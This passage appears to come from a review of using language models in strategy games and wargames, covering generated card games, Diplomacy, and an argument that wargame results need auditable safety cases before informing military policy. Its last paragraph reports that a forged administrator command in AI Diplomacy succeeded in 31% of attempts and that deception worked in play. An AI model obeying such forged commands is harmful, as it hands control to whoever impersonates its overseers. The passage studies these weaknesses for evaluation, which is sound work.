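Another problem with a famous game is that models' training data may include writing about it. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) argue that results on fixed, well-known games don't allow confident predictions about the varied situations in which people use models. Their program generates new card games with hidden information whenever an evaluator needs them. This deals with memorisation, but the games are two-player and zero-sum, so they can't test alliances. Generating new Diplomacy maps in the same way would deal with memorisation and still test alliances.

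The sharpest objection concerns open-ended wargames, simulated conflicts in which players can attempt anything they can describe. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform military planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe enough for that use. Matlin holds that neither ordinary benchmarks nor good results in the wargames themselves can provide one.

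Matlin's strongest argument concerns who decides the outcome of an action. In Diplomacy, each unit has a short list of possible orders, and fixed rules determine the result. In an open-ended wargame, the same language model may play a government, invent the next events and judge whether an ambiguous action succeeds. The failures Matlin identifies include judgements that nobody can inspect and judgements that themselves escalate the conflict. A model could win every game of Diplomacy without being tested for these failures, because the game never asks it to judge outcomes.

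Guan and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference, noting that real diplomacy has almost unlimited options and much hidden information, whereas only the players' conversations are private in the board game. They still expect agents like Richelieu to be useful for real-world analysis.

Benchmark averages can also miss the rare disasters that are the main worry in a crisis. A model that did something disastrous in one game out of 100 would have an 82% chance of completing a 20-game benchmark without doing so.

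The two sides disagree less about ability than it might seem. *Shall We Play a Game?*, an earlier position paper by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), described language models as rapidly approaching expert-level strategic planning. A model could be good enough to win a wargame and still be unsafe to rely on, so evidence for the optimists' claim about ability doesn't refute Matlin's claim about use.

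Failures are more likely than successes to carry over to settings outside the game. Matlin accepts wargames as stress tests, which can expose a weakness but can't prove that a model is safe. The fake administrator's command in AI Diplomacy, which succeeded in 31% of attempts, exposed such a weakness. Duffy and colleagues call the success of such deception perhaps their most concerning finding. A model that obeys a forged command in a board game may well obey one elsewhere, because the weakness doesn't depend on anything specific to Diplomacy.
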